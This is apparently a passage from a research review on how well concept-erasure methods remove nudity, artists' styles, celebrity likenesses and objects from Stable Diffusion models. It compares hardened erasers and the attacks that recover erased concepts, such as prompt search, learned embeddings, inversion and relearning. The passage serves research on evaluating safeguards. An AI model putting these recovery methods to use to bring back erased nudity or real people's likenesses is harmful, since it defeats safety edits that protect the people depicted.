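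In the test with extra noise, Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures per prompt with different amounts of noise and kept the one that CLIP scored highest, so the object had 24 chances to appear. If each ordinary picture from ESD-u had an independent 1% chance of showing the object, at least one in 24 would show it 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, of the time. For ESD-x and UCE, the same calculation gives more than 50%, well above the rates Lu and colleagues found. Real attempts at one prompt aren't independent, so these figures are too high, but the extra tries could still account for much of the result. A comparison of samplers provides stronger evidence. With a standard random sampler and no extra noise, the object appeared in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 20% for ESD-x and 17% for UCE, far more than with the usual deterministic sampler. If those rates come from single pictures, a user could bring objects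 back by changing a common setting.

The NeurIPS version of Lu and colleagues' paper adds a test in which a small classifier steers each denoising step towards the erased concept. This brought back traces of the concept in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of what appears may come from it rather than from the model, much as some may come from the example photographs in an embedding attack.

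M-ErasureBench independently supports the idea of avoidance. Weng and colleagues used the unedited model to find starting noise for existing pictures of objects, then gave that noise to the erased models. The model erased with UCE redrew the object in 95% of cases when the prompt was empty, but in only 35% when the prompt named the object. The 95% alone proves little, because the starting noise supplies much of the picture. The drop is stronger evidence, because it shows that naming an erased object can make the model less likely to draw it.

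The choice of layers also affects how often an attack succeeds. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the embedding attack restored objects about twice as often with ESD-x as with ESD-u. That gap is large enough to distort any comparison that uses one version to erase objects and the other to erase styles.

Gradient ascent comes closest to removing the objects. They returned at most 6.5% of the time in every test except the one with masked pictures. But the resulting model drew unrelated objects in only 52.2% of pictures, compared with 70% to 75% for ESD and UCE. STEREO did similar damage to unrelated objects. It resisted both text attacks but completed the erased object in 21.2% of pictures when the original model ran the first ten steps.

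## How hardened erasure methods change the ranking

Most of the erasers discussed so far were designed to work on ordinary prompts. Researchers have since built hardened erasers meant to withstand attacks too. With hardened erasers, nudity is usually not the concept that returns most often, though few of the tests were hard enough to be conclusive.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial erasure alternates between attacking a model and repairing it. AdvUnlearn, the best-known example, begins each round with a search for an input c* close to the concept's name c. The search looks for the input that minimises

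‖ε(x,c*,t) − ε₀(x,c,t)‖²,

where ε is the prediction of the partly erased model and ε₀ that of the original. A small value means that c* makes the erased model behave as the original did when asked for the concept. The eraser then trains the model on c* instead of c, with ESD's reversed prediction as the target, and searches again. Zhang and colleagues found that this training made the generator much worse at ordinary pictures, so they added a penalty for changing its response to a set of harmless prompts.

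AEGIS, by Li and colleagues, also changes the target. ESD and AdvUnlearn push the prediction away from the concept's name, whereas AEGIS pushes it away from a learned vector c′ that should lie nearer the centre of the related words:

target = ε₀(x,t) − η[ε₀(x,c′,t) − ε₀(x,t)].

Instead of using harmless prompts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move. If g_e is the gradient for erasing and g_r the gradient for staying close to the original weights, it checks whether the two conflict. When they do, it trains with

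g_e − ω(⟨g_e,g_r⟩ ÷ ‖g_r‖²)g_r,

which removes part of the erasing step that would carry the weights further from where they started. The factor ω grows from 0 towards 1, so erasure has priority early on.

For nudity, the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack succeeded in 76.05% of cases against ESD, 64.79% against AdvUnlearn, 5.63% (eight of 142 prompts) against AdvUnlearn with the new target, and 8.45% (twelve prompts) against the full AEGIS method. NudeNet classified all of these pictures, and because it produces false positives, the few successes against the last two methods may not show any nudity.

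The table compares nudity with other concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each cell, the first figure is for UnlearnDiffAtk and the second is for P4D, a similar prompt attack.

| Concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73% / 88% | 65% / 80% | 14% / 46% | 8% / 12% |
| Van Gogh | 36% / 62% | 38% / 58% | 30% / 48% | 12% / 36% |
| Church | 60% / 70% | 58% / 62% | 28% / 42% | 6% / 28% |
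| Parachute | 58% / 76% | 52% / 72% | – | 16% / 34% |
| Tench | 48% / 62% | 40% / 62% | – | 6% / 20% |
| Garbage truck | 26% / 38% | 24% / 36% | – | 8% / 14% |

After erasure with ESD, nudity is the concept that returns most often under both attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. After erasure with AEGIS, nudity returns least often under P4D, and the gaps between it and Van Gogh's style and parachutes are too wide to be chance. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the return rates after AEGIS are too close together to rank the concepts.

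The advantage for nudity does not hold in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from AEGIS in 27% of cases, Van Gogh's style in 28% and churches in 16%. Li and colleagues suspect that concepts are more entangled in the newer model, which has a different text encoder and training data, but they didn't test this.

### Hardening the text encoder or the denoising network

AdvUnlearn looks weak in this comparison partly because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network. Zhang and colleagues had found that hardening the text encoder worked better, and that the same hardened encoder could work in several generators.

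*VisualErase* used publicly available versions of the methods it compared, which for AdvUnlearn presumably means the hardened text encoder. With that version, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 23% of cases according to NudeNet, instead of 65%, and Van Gogh's style in 2% instead of 38%. The two studies agree closely on nudity for ESD, FMN and UCE, so different test conditions probably don't explain the gap. AEGIS's lead over AdvUnlearn on nudity shrinks from 56 percentage points to about 15.

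Hardening the encoder leaves the denoising network able to draw everything it could before, so an attack that doesn't depend on text should still succeed. The results for *VisualErase*'s rivals fit this expectation.

### Training on pairs of pictures

*VisualErase* doesn't search for attacks during training. It starts from a picture that shows the concept and an edited copy that doesn't: a realistic version of a Van Gogh painting, Taylor Swift's photograph with another face, or a nude with clothes added. The rest of the picture should stay the same. After adding noise to the original, the method trains the generator to denoise it into the edited copy. If z_t is the noisy original, z′ the clean copy in compressed form, and α_t and σ_t the strengths of picture and noise at step t, the target prediction is

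(z_t − α_t z′) ÷ σ_t.

The model must give this prediction both with the original's caption and with an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters most. When the researchers trained the model to remove Van Gogh's style using captions alone, the text-free inversion attack TINA+ still recovered the style in 66% of cases. The rate was 2% with the empty prompt alone and 0% with both.

The next table shows how hardened methods perform as attacks rely less on words. The nudity figures use the stricter check for recognisable anatomy.

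| Concept and attack | Unerased | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 96% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, embedding attack | 60% | 8% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, TINA+ | 76% | 60% | 68% | 46% | 0% |
| Taylor Swift, UnlearnDiffAtk | 100% | 98% | – | 0% | 8% |
| Taylor Swift, embedding attack | 84% | 76% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Taylor Swift, TINA+ | 100% | 96% | – | 94% | 6% |
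| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 39.8% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Nudity, embedding attack | 3.5% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Nudity, TINA+ | 42.4% | 39.0% | 44.9% | 47.5% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn stops nearly all the prompt attacks, but an embedding attack still recovers nudity and Van Gogh's style about equally often. STEREO, which trains against learned vectors, stops the embedding attack too. Yet TINA+ recovers nudity and Taylor Swift from STEREO about as often as from the unerased model, and Van Gogh's style at about 60% of the original rate. So a method can withstand attacks through the model's input and still leave much of the model's ability to draw the concept.

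The zeros for *VisualErase* partly answer the objection that inversion exaggerates what a model retains, because this model still generates ordinary scenes well but fails to reproduce the Van Goghs and nudes. However, it was trained to turn noisy pictures of the concept into something else, which is close to what TINA+ tests, so it may have learned to disrupt such pictures without fully losing the concept. For nudity, some of its outputs show censor-style blurring instead of clothing, and the stricter check counts strong blur as successful erasure.

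### Does nudity need different layers?

*VisualErase* removes Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift's likeness by training the attention layers, and nudity by training selected weights outside cross-attention. Gandikota and colleagues similarly recommend training the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) to erase styles and the other layers (ESD-u) to erase nudity.

If the reason is that nudity is less tied to text, editing the cross-attention layers, which take in the prompt, should erase it less effectively. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) supports this, finding that training the layers outside cross-attention left less nudity at every detector threshold. The paper argues that a few words can describe an object or a style, but not everything that leads to nudity.

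But training only the cross-attention layers can be enough with a different training objective. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) did this and reduced nudity well below the level of ESD-x. The choice of layers also doesn't follow the supposed difference between nudity and clearly named concepts. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), which introduced the eraser SPM, used ESD-u for named characters as well as nudity. Violence also appears without being requested, yet Chen and colleagues found that ESD-u removed less of it than ESD-x did.

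*VisualErase* tested its choice directly. The FID figures measure how much generated everyday scenes differ from real photographs, so lower is better. The unerased model scores 14.0.

| Weights trained | Number, in millions | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Van Gogh, FID | Nudity, TINA+ | Nudity, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 46% | 21.1 | – | – |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 2% | 17.4 | – | – |
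| All attention | 93.5 | 0% | 14.7 | 6.8% | 15.5 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 0% | 14.5 | 0.8% | 16.7 |
| Selected 10% outside cross-attention | 81.5 | – | – | 0% | 15.5 |

Van Gogh's style also survives when the edit changes only the cross-attention keys and values, which link the text to the image. Training the weights outside cross-attention removes the style about as well as training all the attention layers, so removing it doesn't require editing the weights that process the prompt. Both of these sets of weights include self-attention, which never receives the prompt.

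For nudity, the selected 10% are the weights with the largest average gradients on the training pairs. Training them gives the same FID as training the attention layers and removes the last 6.8% of recoveries, about eight cases. The benefit is real but small, and the researchers found it by trying six settings for nudity. The split therefore looks more like tuning than evidence that nudity is stored somewhere else. Nudity may still be less tied to particular words, but these experiments don't establish that.

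### Cutting weights and suppressing features

Some methods try to remove the parts of a network that an attack reactivates. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) compared the activity of neurons before and after erasure. The neurons whose activity ESD reduced most were also the ones that attack prompts changed most. Their method uses ESD's objective to choose which weights to set to zero, so that no prompt can restore those connections. In the nudity experiment, it set about 0.0012% of all weights to zero.

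The pruned version of ESD reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 60% to 14% for nudity, and from 48% to 10% for Van Gogh's style under the top-3 rule. The average for four objects fell only from 27.5% to 19.5%, and churches became the concept that returned most often, at 36%. Pruning helped most with the two concepts that had been easiest to recover. As with ESD, Yang and colleagues edited the cross-attention layers for style and the other layers for both nudity and objects, so the choice of layers can't explain why nudity improved more than objects.

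Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) take a more targeted approach in *Concept Acupuncturist*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activity in one block of the generator as a combination of a few features. To find the features for a concept, they compare each feature's share of the total activity on prompts with and without the concept. They then calculate what the block would produce with those features reversed and train it to produce that output, so the finished generator doesn't need the autoencoder.

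In the example pictures, suppressing one feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches did not remove the church. Nudity was also the easiest of four concepts to erase from SDXL-Turbo, a newer Stable Diffusion model that generates a picture in one to four steps. In the table, SDXL is the slower model that SDXL-Turbo is derived from. The transferred prompts are attack prompts that an earlier search found on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

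| Concept | SDXL-Turbo, before → after | Surviving share | SDXL, after | Version 1.4, after | SDXL-Turbo, transferred prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 88 → 2% | 3% | 1% | 4% | 37 → 6% |
| Van Gogh | 92 → 38% | 41% | 6% | 8% | 14 → 8% |
| Church | 99 → 30% | 30% | 36% | 4% | 44 → 16% |
| Parachute | 98 → 54% | 55% | 0% | 2% | 29 → 22% |

Parachutes are the hardest concept to remove from SDXL-Turbo and the easiest to remove from SDXL. Tuning may partly explain the ranking on SDXL-Turbo. Xiahou and colleagues reversed the main feature with a factor of −8 for nudity but only −5 for parachutes, and they weighted the protection of other content ten times as heavily for parachutes. They chose these settings for the best balance between erasure and picture quality, so they may have removed parachutes less strongly because stronger removal would have harmed picture quality too much.

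When a prompt leads to nudity, the method also sometimes removes the whole person instead of only the nudity. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a replacement such as "clothed". People still appear normally under other prompts.

### What hardening costs

Li and colleagues measured FID on 10,000 captions from COCO. The unerased model scores 16.70, and the table shows how much each eraser adds.

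| Eraser | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| AEGIS | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

By this measure, erasing some objects does far more damage than erasing nudity or Van Gogh's style, and AEGIS does less damage than plain ESD for all six concepts. Other methods resist attacks but reduce picture quality. ScissorHands, which prunes weights aggressively, limits UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 6% for churches, the same as AEGIS, but raises FID to 68.

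*VisualErase* starts from an unerased model with an FID of 14.0. After erasure, FID is 15.5 for nudity, 14.7 for Van Gogh and 13.8 for Taylor Swift. STEREO worsens FID most for Taylor Swift, to 18.3, and its pictures also match their captions less well.

FID on everyday scenes may miss the damage that matters most for styles and nudity. COCO has many trucks and buildings but few paintings. Tests of neighbouring concepts rank the methods in nearly the opposite order. In the EraseBench results, AdvUnlearn harmed similar objects barely more than ESD did, but it harmed the styles of similar painters much more. AdvUnlearn also did far more damage than ESD on Komaei Koma and colleagues' prompts rewritten without nudity. Neither the AEGIS nor the *VisualErase* study checked how well other painters' styles survive, and *VisualErase* didn't check other celebrities.

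### Whether the attacks were hard enough

Nudity is no longer clearly the easiest concept to recover once an eraser is built to resist prompt attacks. For example, the stronger prompt search RECORD recovered churches and garbage trucks more often than nudity from AdvUnlearn, one such eraser.

An attack can adapt to a defence in two ways. It can search against the finished model's weights, as UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D did for AEGIS and the pruned models, or researchers can design it around what the defence leaves unprotected, which none of these studies did. AEGIS trains against one learned token at a time, and the attacks in its tests used three to five, which is a harder test but still the same kind of search. Li and colleagues didn't run an embedding attack, the kind that got past AdvUnlearn in the *VisualErase* tests.

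*VisualErase* tests its defence against seven attacks, the widest range. The hardest, TINA+, comes from largely the same research group as the defence, so an attack by outsiders would be valuable. The evidence for Concept Acupuncturist is weaker because its attack prompts came from an older generator and were not adapted to the edited model. Even on the unedited SDXL-Turbo, they produced Van Gogh's style only 14% of the time.

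None of the studies of AEGIS, *VisualErase*, pruning or Concept Acupuncturist included a relearning attack. Xiahou and colleagues explicitly exclude later weight changes from the threats they consider, even though one of their two scenarios is a model that anyone can download.

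## What breadth and training frequency predict

Researchers commonly give two explanations for why some erased concepts return and others don't. One is that broad concepts, such as nudity and violence, are harder to erase than narrow ones, such as a single face. The other is that a model learns a concept more thoroughly when it is common in the training data, so more of it remains after an edit for an attack to recover. Both are plausible, but few researchers have measured how broad the concepts they erase are or how often they appear in the training data.

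### Four parts of breadth

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write that existing methods can erase Pikachu or Elon Musk but struggle with "sexual" or "violent" content, because such concepts have many wordings and many appearances. A concept can have one of these without the other. Dogs vary enormously in appearance, but most requests for one use the word "dog" or the name of a breed. Breadth is easier to test when split into parts that researchers can measure separately:

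| Part of breadth | Possible measure in the unedited model |
|---|---|
| Number of phrasings | Share of prompts without the concept's name that still produce it |
| Visual variety | How widely the concept's pictures spread out in an image encoder's space |
| Number of sub-concepts | Count of distinct kinds, such as riots and gunfights within violence |
| Entanglement | Share of the concept's internal activity that overlaps with concepts the model must keep |

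Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, came close to measuring the number of phrasings. They collected words that often accompany an object in the captions of training images, then wrote prompts that used those words without naming the object, such as a jockey at a racetrack for a horse. Given these prompts for dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, the unedited model produced the object in an average of 58.7% of images. The standard deviation across the five objects was 38 points, so this part of breadth varies greatly even among everyday nouns.

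Pham, Nguyen and colleagues added noise to a prompt's text vectors and found that the unedited model often still drew the concept. This suggests measuring the range of phrasings that produce a concept by how much noise it takes to make the concept disappear, instead of relying on a list of wordings.

Cai and colleagues provide most of a method for measuring a concept's visual variety. They generate pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept, encode the pictures with CLIP, and subtract one encoding from the other. They then sort the differences into clusters and call the centre of each cluster a prototype. During generation, their eraser picks the prototype closest to the user's prompt and steers the picture away from it.

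The researchers used 16 prototypes for harmful concepts, two for cartoon characters such as Snoopy, and one for each painter's style. They chose these numbers without measuring how broad each concept is. Picasso, for example, gets a single prototype although he painted in several very different styles. They tried values from 1 to 128 only for sexual and "shocking" content, where detections fell as the number rose to 16. They didn't run the same test on Snoopy or Van Gogh, so nobody knows whether narrow concepts would also benefit from more prototypes.

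The number of sub-concepts also depends on how someone chooses to divide a concept. Cai and colleagues divide violence into bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and show examples in which two earlier methods suppress the bloodshed but leave the gunfights and riots. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* divides sexual content into groups such as naked bodies and sexual acts, each with its own example pictures.

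### Measuring entanglement

Wang and colleagues give entanglement an exact definition. They take prompts that make the unedited model draw a dog and record the average activity each prompt causes in one cross-attention layer, halfway through denoising. The resulting points form the dog's region, and the *entanglement coefficient* is

κ = volume of the region shared with other concepts ÷ volume of the whole region.

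In practice, they estimate κ as the share of a concept's points that lie close to a point from a neighbouring concept, where "close" means within the median distance between the concept's own points. The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

They then prove a lower limit on the damage an eraser must do:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) ÷ L.

ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the erased model still draws the target, and γ is the average change in the model's activity for other concepts. L limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activity changes. If a model almost always drew a dog for some prompt and now does so with a chance of at most ε, its activity for that prompt must have changed by at least about (1 − ε) ÷ L. A share κ of the dog's region also belongs to other concepts, so their activity changes too.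 Concluding this requires a further assumption, because κ is a share of the dog's region, not of the other concepts' prompts.

Rearranging the formula turns it into a prediction about recovery:

ε ≥ 1 − Lγ ÷ κ.

If a developer limits the damage so that Lγ equals 0.2, some prompt must still succeed at least 26% of the time for castles and at least 78% for dogs. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula covers only text prompts, but they show how entanglement could make a concept return more often when developers want to protect its neighbours.

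The tests support the prediction about damage. None of the thirteen erasers, averaged over five objects, both removed more than 90% of the target when prompted by name and kept more than 80% of its neighbours. STEREO, the adversarial eraser, removed nearly all the targets, but neighbours fell to 32% of their level in the unedited model after it erased castles, 28% for cats, 15% for horses, 14% for bears and 2% for dogs, which is the order κ predicts.

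However, the dog's neighbours include "puppy" and "labrador", and the horse's include "mare" and "foal". An eraser that removes dogs should also remove labradors, so some of this damage is successful erasure. The word "mare" alone gives the horse a κ of 0.78, almost its full value of 0.81. For these animals, the coefficient therefore partly measures sub-concepts, which are another part of breadth.

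The trend was much weaker for five more targets: snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Their κ ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, but preservation of neighbours, averaged over four erasers, fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

Some of the overlap comes from outside the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between their five targets in Flux's text encoder, yet erasing a dog, cat or castle from Flux with ESD reduced neighbours to between 36% and 41%, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. They could not estimate κ inside Flux's image network, so they couldn't check whether the more entangled concepts were damaged more.

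Whether entanglement predicts recovery under attack remains open. Wang and colleagues tested indirect prompts but didn't search for attack prompts or learn new input vectors, and all their targets were objects. Their closest evidence comes from SDXL, where dogs were the most entangled of three targets and ESD removed them least well. It suppressed 77% of images for prompts that named dogs, compared with 99% for cats.

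### The argument from breadth, premise by premise

The argument that breadth makes concepts return has four premises:

1. Nudity and violence are broader than styles, likenesses and objects.
2. An eraser that trains on a few words or pictures covers a smaller part of a broad concept.
3. The model can still draw the parts that the eraser didn't cover.
4. The more an eraser leaves uncovered, the more often an attack succeeds.

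Whether the first premise is true depends on how breadth is measured. In the EMMA benchmark, when given long descriptions that didn't name the concept, the unedited model drew objects about twice as often as unsafe content. Everyday objects might therefore be the broadest kind if breadth means the number of phrasings that produce a concept, although the two rates come from different detectors. Violence probably has more sub-concepts than a church, and nudity perhaps has more visual variety, but nobody has measured either property for all four kinds.

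The best evidence for the second and third premises comes from objects. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", almost all cars remained, but erasing "car" removed most of them. Both tests used the same six erasers and the same detector, so the difference mainly reflects how much the erased word covers. Coverage can be incomplete even for narrow concepts. Training on varied scenes instead of a bare name also improved the erasure of celebrities, who are about as narrow as a concept can be.

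Using longer lists of words for nudity in the edit made some erasure methods worse, so erasure doesn't fail only because the edit leaves out parts of a concept.

The evidence fits the fourth premise least well. Nudity and violence are both broad, and they survived prompt attacks about equally well, as the argument predicts. But under ordinary prompts, which of the two survives more depends on the eraser. In rates that Cai and colleagues compiled for I2P, ESD left sexual content at 30% of its original rate and violence at 16%, while RECE left them at 16% and 35%. A concept is equally broad whichever eraser is used, so breadth can't explain the reversal on its own.

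Picasso fits the argument better. His work varies more than Van Gogh's, and his style returned more often under nearly every attack in the study by Tae and colleagues. But this compares only two painters, and the classifier may be biased towards Picasso.

Relationships count against the argument. Hugging should be a very broad concept, because a hug can involve any two people, in any clothes and any place. But in Tae and colleagues' relearning tests, relationships returned less often than cars, cats or shadows. The strict CLIP test probably explains part of the difference.

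Breadth predicts the return of likenesses even less well. A celebrity has essentially one name and one face, so an erased face should stay gone. But a prompt attack nearly always recovered Taylor Swift's likeness after ESD had erased it, and actors returned about as readily as objects under an embedding attack.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results without using attack prompts or learned input vectors. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to a concept less strongly in the erased model than in the original. It then added a fixed combination of those features to the erased model's activity during generation, leaving the weights and prompt unchanged. The table shows how often each concept returned and the average for each group.

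| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, bicycle, truck, fire hydrant | 85% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Four painters' styles (three for MACE) | 28% | 14% | 25% | 32% |
| Three characters and a logo | 30% | 14% | 29% | 10% |

Objects returned more often than nudity with three of the four erasers. Fire hydrants, which vary far less visually than nudity, returned in 92% of cases with UCE, compared with 59% for nudity. Among the styles, Seurat's dots returned in 94% of cases with ESD-x, while Monet's style never returned with any eraser.

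These rates have two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues ran each test with two ways of choosing which parts of the network to change, and published only the better result. The added features come from the original model, so they may supply some of the concept themselves. Random features almost never brought a concept back with these four erasers, but that doesn't rule this out, and some successful pictures show only a texture or part of the object.

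Breadth therefore helps predict which ordinary prompts will get past an eraser, especially when the erased word is general and a user asks for a specific kind of that thing. It does not predict well which concepts an attacker can recover.

### How many images a model needs

The argument from frequency is that a model learns a concept better when it has trained on more pictures of it, so an edit to erase the concept leaves more for an attacker to recover. Researchers have tested the effect on learning much more than the effect on recovery.

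Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a face or a style. They compared people and styles that already differed in how often they appeared in the training data. The ideal experiment would have trained many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, but by their estimate it would have cost about $10 million per concept. They used 400 concepts in each of four groups and generated 1,000 pictures per concept.

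To count the training images of each person or style, the researchers searched the captions for the name and then used a recognition model to check whether each picture showed that person or style. On average, only 60% of these pictures did. The researchers scored imitation by how similar the generated pictures were to the training pictures. They then sorted the people and styles by image count and used an algorithm to find the first point at which the average score changed sharply.

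| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise the thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although the lowest is 112. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the threshold, and their ratings matched the threshold's predictions 82.5% of the time.

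Individuals can depart from their group's threshold, however. The model seemed to imitate the actor Thandiwe Newton too well for someone with 172 images, until the researchers found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". It imitated Cacee Cobb poorly even though she had 706 images, well above the threshold, but only six of those showed her alone. Politicians may have a lower threshold because they appeared alone in about twice as many images as celebrities did.

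The algorithm is designed to detect jumps, so it could report one even on a fairly steady slope. The thresholds are therefore best read as estimates of where recognisable imitation begins, not as evidence that one more picture suddenly makes a person recognisable.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, describe such a slope. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training data and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including 24 image generators. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

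performance ≈ a + b · log(frequency).

Each tenfold increase in images therefore gives roughly the same improvement, so going from 100 to 1,000 images helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

Udandarao and colleagues' main results for image generators use a score for how attractive the pictures look, which doesn't measure whether they contain the right concept. They found similar trends with human ratings and with scores for how well pictures match their prompts. Their most careful checks, such as removing the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, used models that recognise pictures rather than generate them.

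The threshold and the slope are compatible. A model may produce no recognisable likeness of a person from a few dozen pictures, start to imitate them after a few hundred, and improve slowly over thousands more.

A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that relates a concept's training frequency to how hard it is to erase. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Frequent concepts may have more ways to return after erasure, but they may also be easier for an erasure method to target. For instance, if the model has only weakly learned a concept's name, the change that the name makes to the model's prediction, which ESD reverses, is weak and may have little to do with the concept.

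### Recovering what a model never learned

Pham and colleagues ran two controls for their embedding attack, both on models with nothing erased, and these provide the evidence that an attack needs some earlier learning.

One control used four film characters. The researchers searched Stable Diffusion's training data and found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. The learned vectors reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two. Comparing Miles Morales with Gwen Stacy is most useful because both appear in the same animated films.

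The other control leaves less doubt about what was in the training data. It compares two small models trained on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros. The attack reproduced zeros less well on the model trained without them. That model could still have learned to draw curves from sixes, eights and nines, so learning a concept's parts was not enough for the attack to reproduce it equally well.

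Pham and colleagues present both controls through example pictures and give no success rates. The controls support the claim that a concept is harder to recover if the model barely learned it, but they can't show how many training images a concept needs before it becomes easier to recover. Four characters and one digit are also too few to show whether a concept with 10,000 images returns more easily than one with 1,000.

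### A worked example with ten objects

Pham and colleagues' main experiment can roughly test the second half of the frequency argument. If common concepts are easier to recover and the unedited model draws them more reliably, the objects it draws best should also return most often.

Rank the ten Imagenette objects by how often the unedited model draws them, then by how often the embedding attack recovers them after ESD. If d is the difference between an object's two ranks and n is the number of objects, the rank correlation is

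ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)].

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here, the squared differences add up to 121, so ρ = 1 − 726 ÷ 990, or about 0.27. With ten objects, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Even this weak relationship depends on the cassette player, which ranks last in both lists. Without it, the correlation is about zero. Leaving out only the golf ball raises the correlation to 0.42, because the unedited model draws it very well but the attack rarely recovers it.

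The same calculation for the other erasers that edit weights gives higher values:

| Eraser | All ten objects | Without the cassette player |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| FMN | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| UCE | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| AC | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.67 | 0.57 |

All five correlations are positive with the full set, so looking only at ESD would make the relationship seem weaker than it usually is. But the five results are far from independent because they share the same ten base rates. Some positive correlation would appear even if frequency had no effect, because a classifier that often fails to recognise cassette players will do so both before erasure and after an attack.

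Using the surviving share reduces this problem. For ESD, the correlation between base rate and surviving share is −0.38, so objects the model drew better tended to keep somewhat less of their original rate. This correlation is biased in the opposite direction, because a higher base rate makes the share smaller. Neither correlation is good evidence that better-drawn objects are easier to recover from ESD.

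Base rates are also only a rough stand-in for training frequency. They partly reflect the classifier's mistakes, as with the cassette player. They also depend on how easy an object is to draw and whether it usually appears alone or in crowded scenes, where it is harder to recognize. Because base rates stop rising near 100%, two objects could have almost the same rate even if one appeared a hundred times as often in training.

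Actual counts would avoid some of these problems. Udandarao and colleagues included ImageNet's classes in their concept list and released their data, so researchers could compare the counts with recovery rates, though they would still need more than ten objects.

### A threshold without a clear gradient

A concept might be recoverable only if it appears in the training data often enough for the model to learn it sufficiently. Each increase in frequency could also make the concept easier to bring back.

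The evidence for a threshold is reasonably good. Verma and colleagues found little imitation of faces and styles with very few training images, and Pham and colleagues' attack struggled with poorly represented characters. But the two studies measured different things. A model needs a few hundred images of a concept before it responds to the concept's name. It may need a different number before an attacker can recover the concept with a learned vector. Nobody has erased concepts above and below the threshold and then tried to recover them.

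There is much less evidence for a gradient above the threshold. ESD changed the styles of famous and less famous artists by similar amounts, but this result doesn't measure recovery. In one comparison, a model trained on filtered data generated only slightly fewer nude images than a model trained without that filtering. This suggests that even a large cut in frequency may have a small effect, but the two models also differed in other ways.

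The choice of test concepts may be hiding a link between training frequency and how easily erased concepts return. Researchers usually erase things that the unedited model draws well, which excludes most rare concepts. Van Gogh has about 213,000 training images, more than 800 times the highest threshold for styles. If most tested concepts are this far above the threshold, differences in frequency may matter less than the prompt, the detector or the eraser. A proper test would use artists with a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of images, erase each artist's style in the same way, and attack each erasure with the same number of example pictures.
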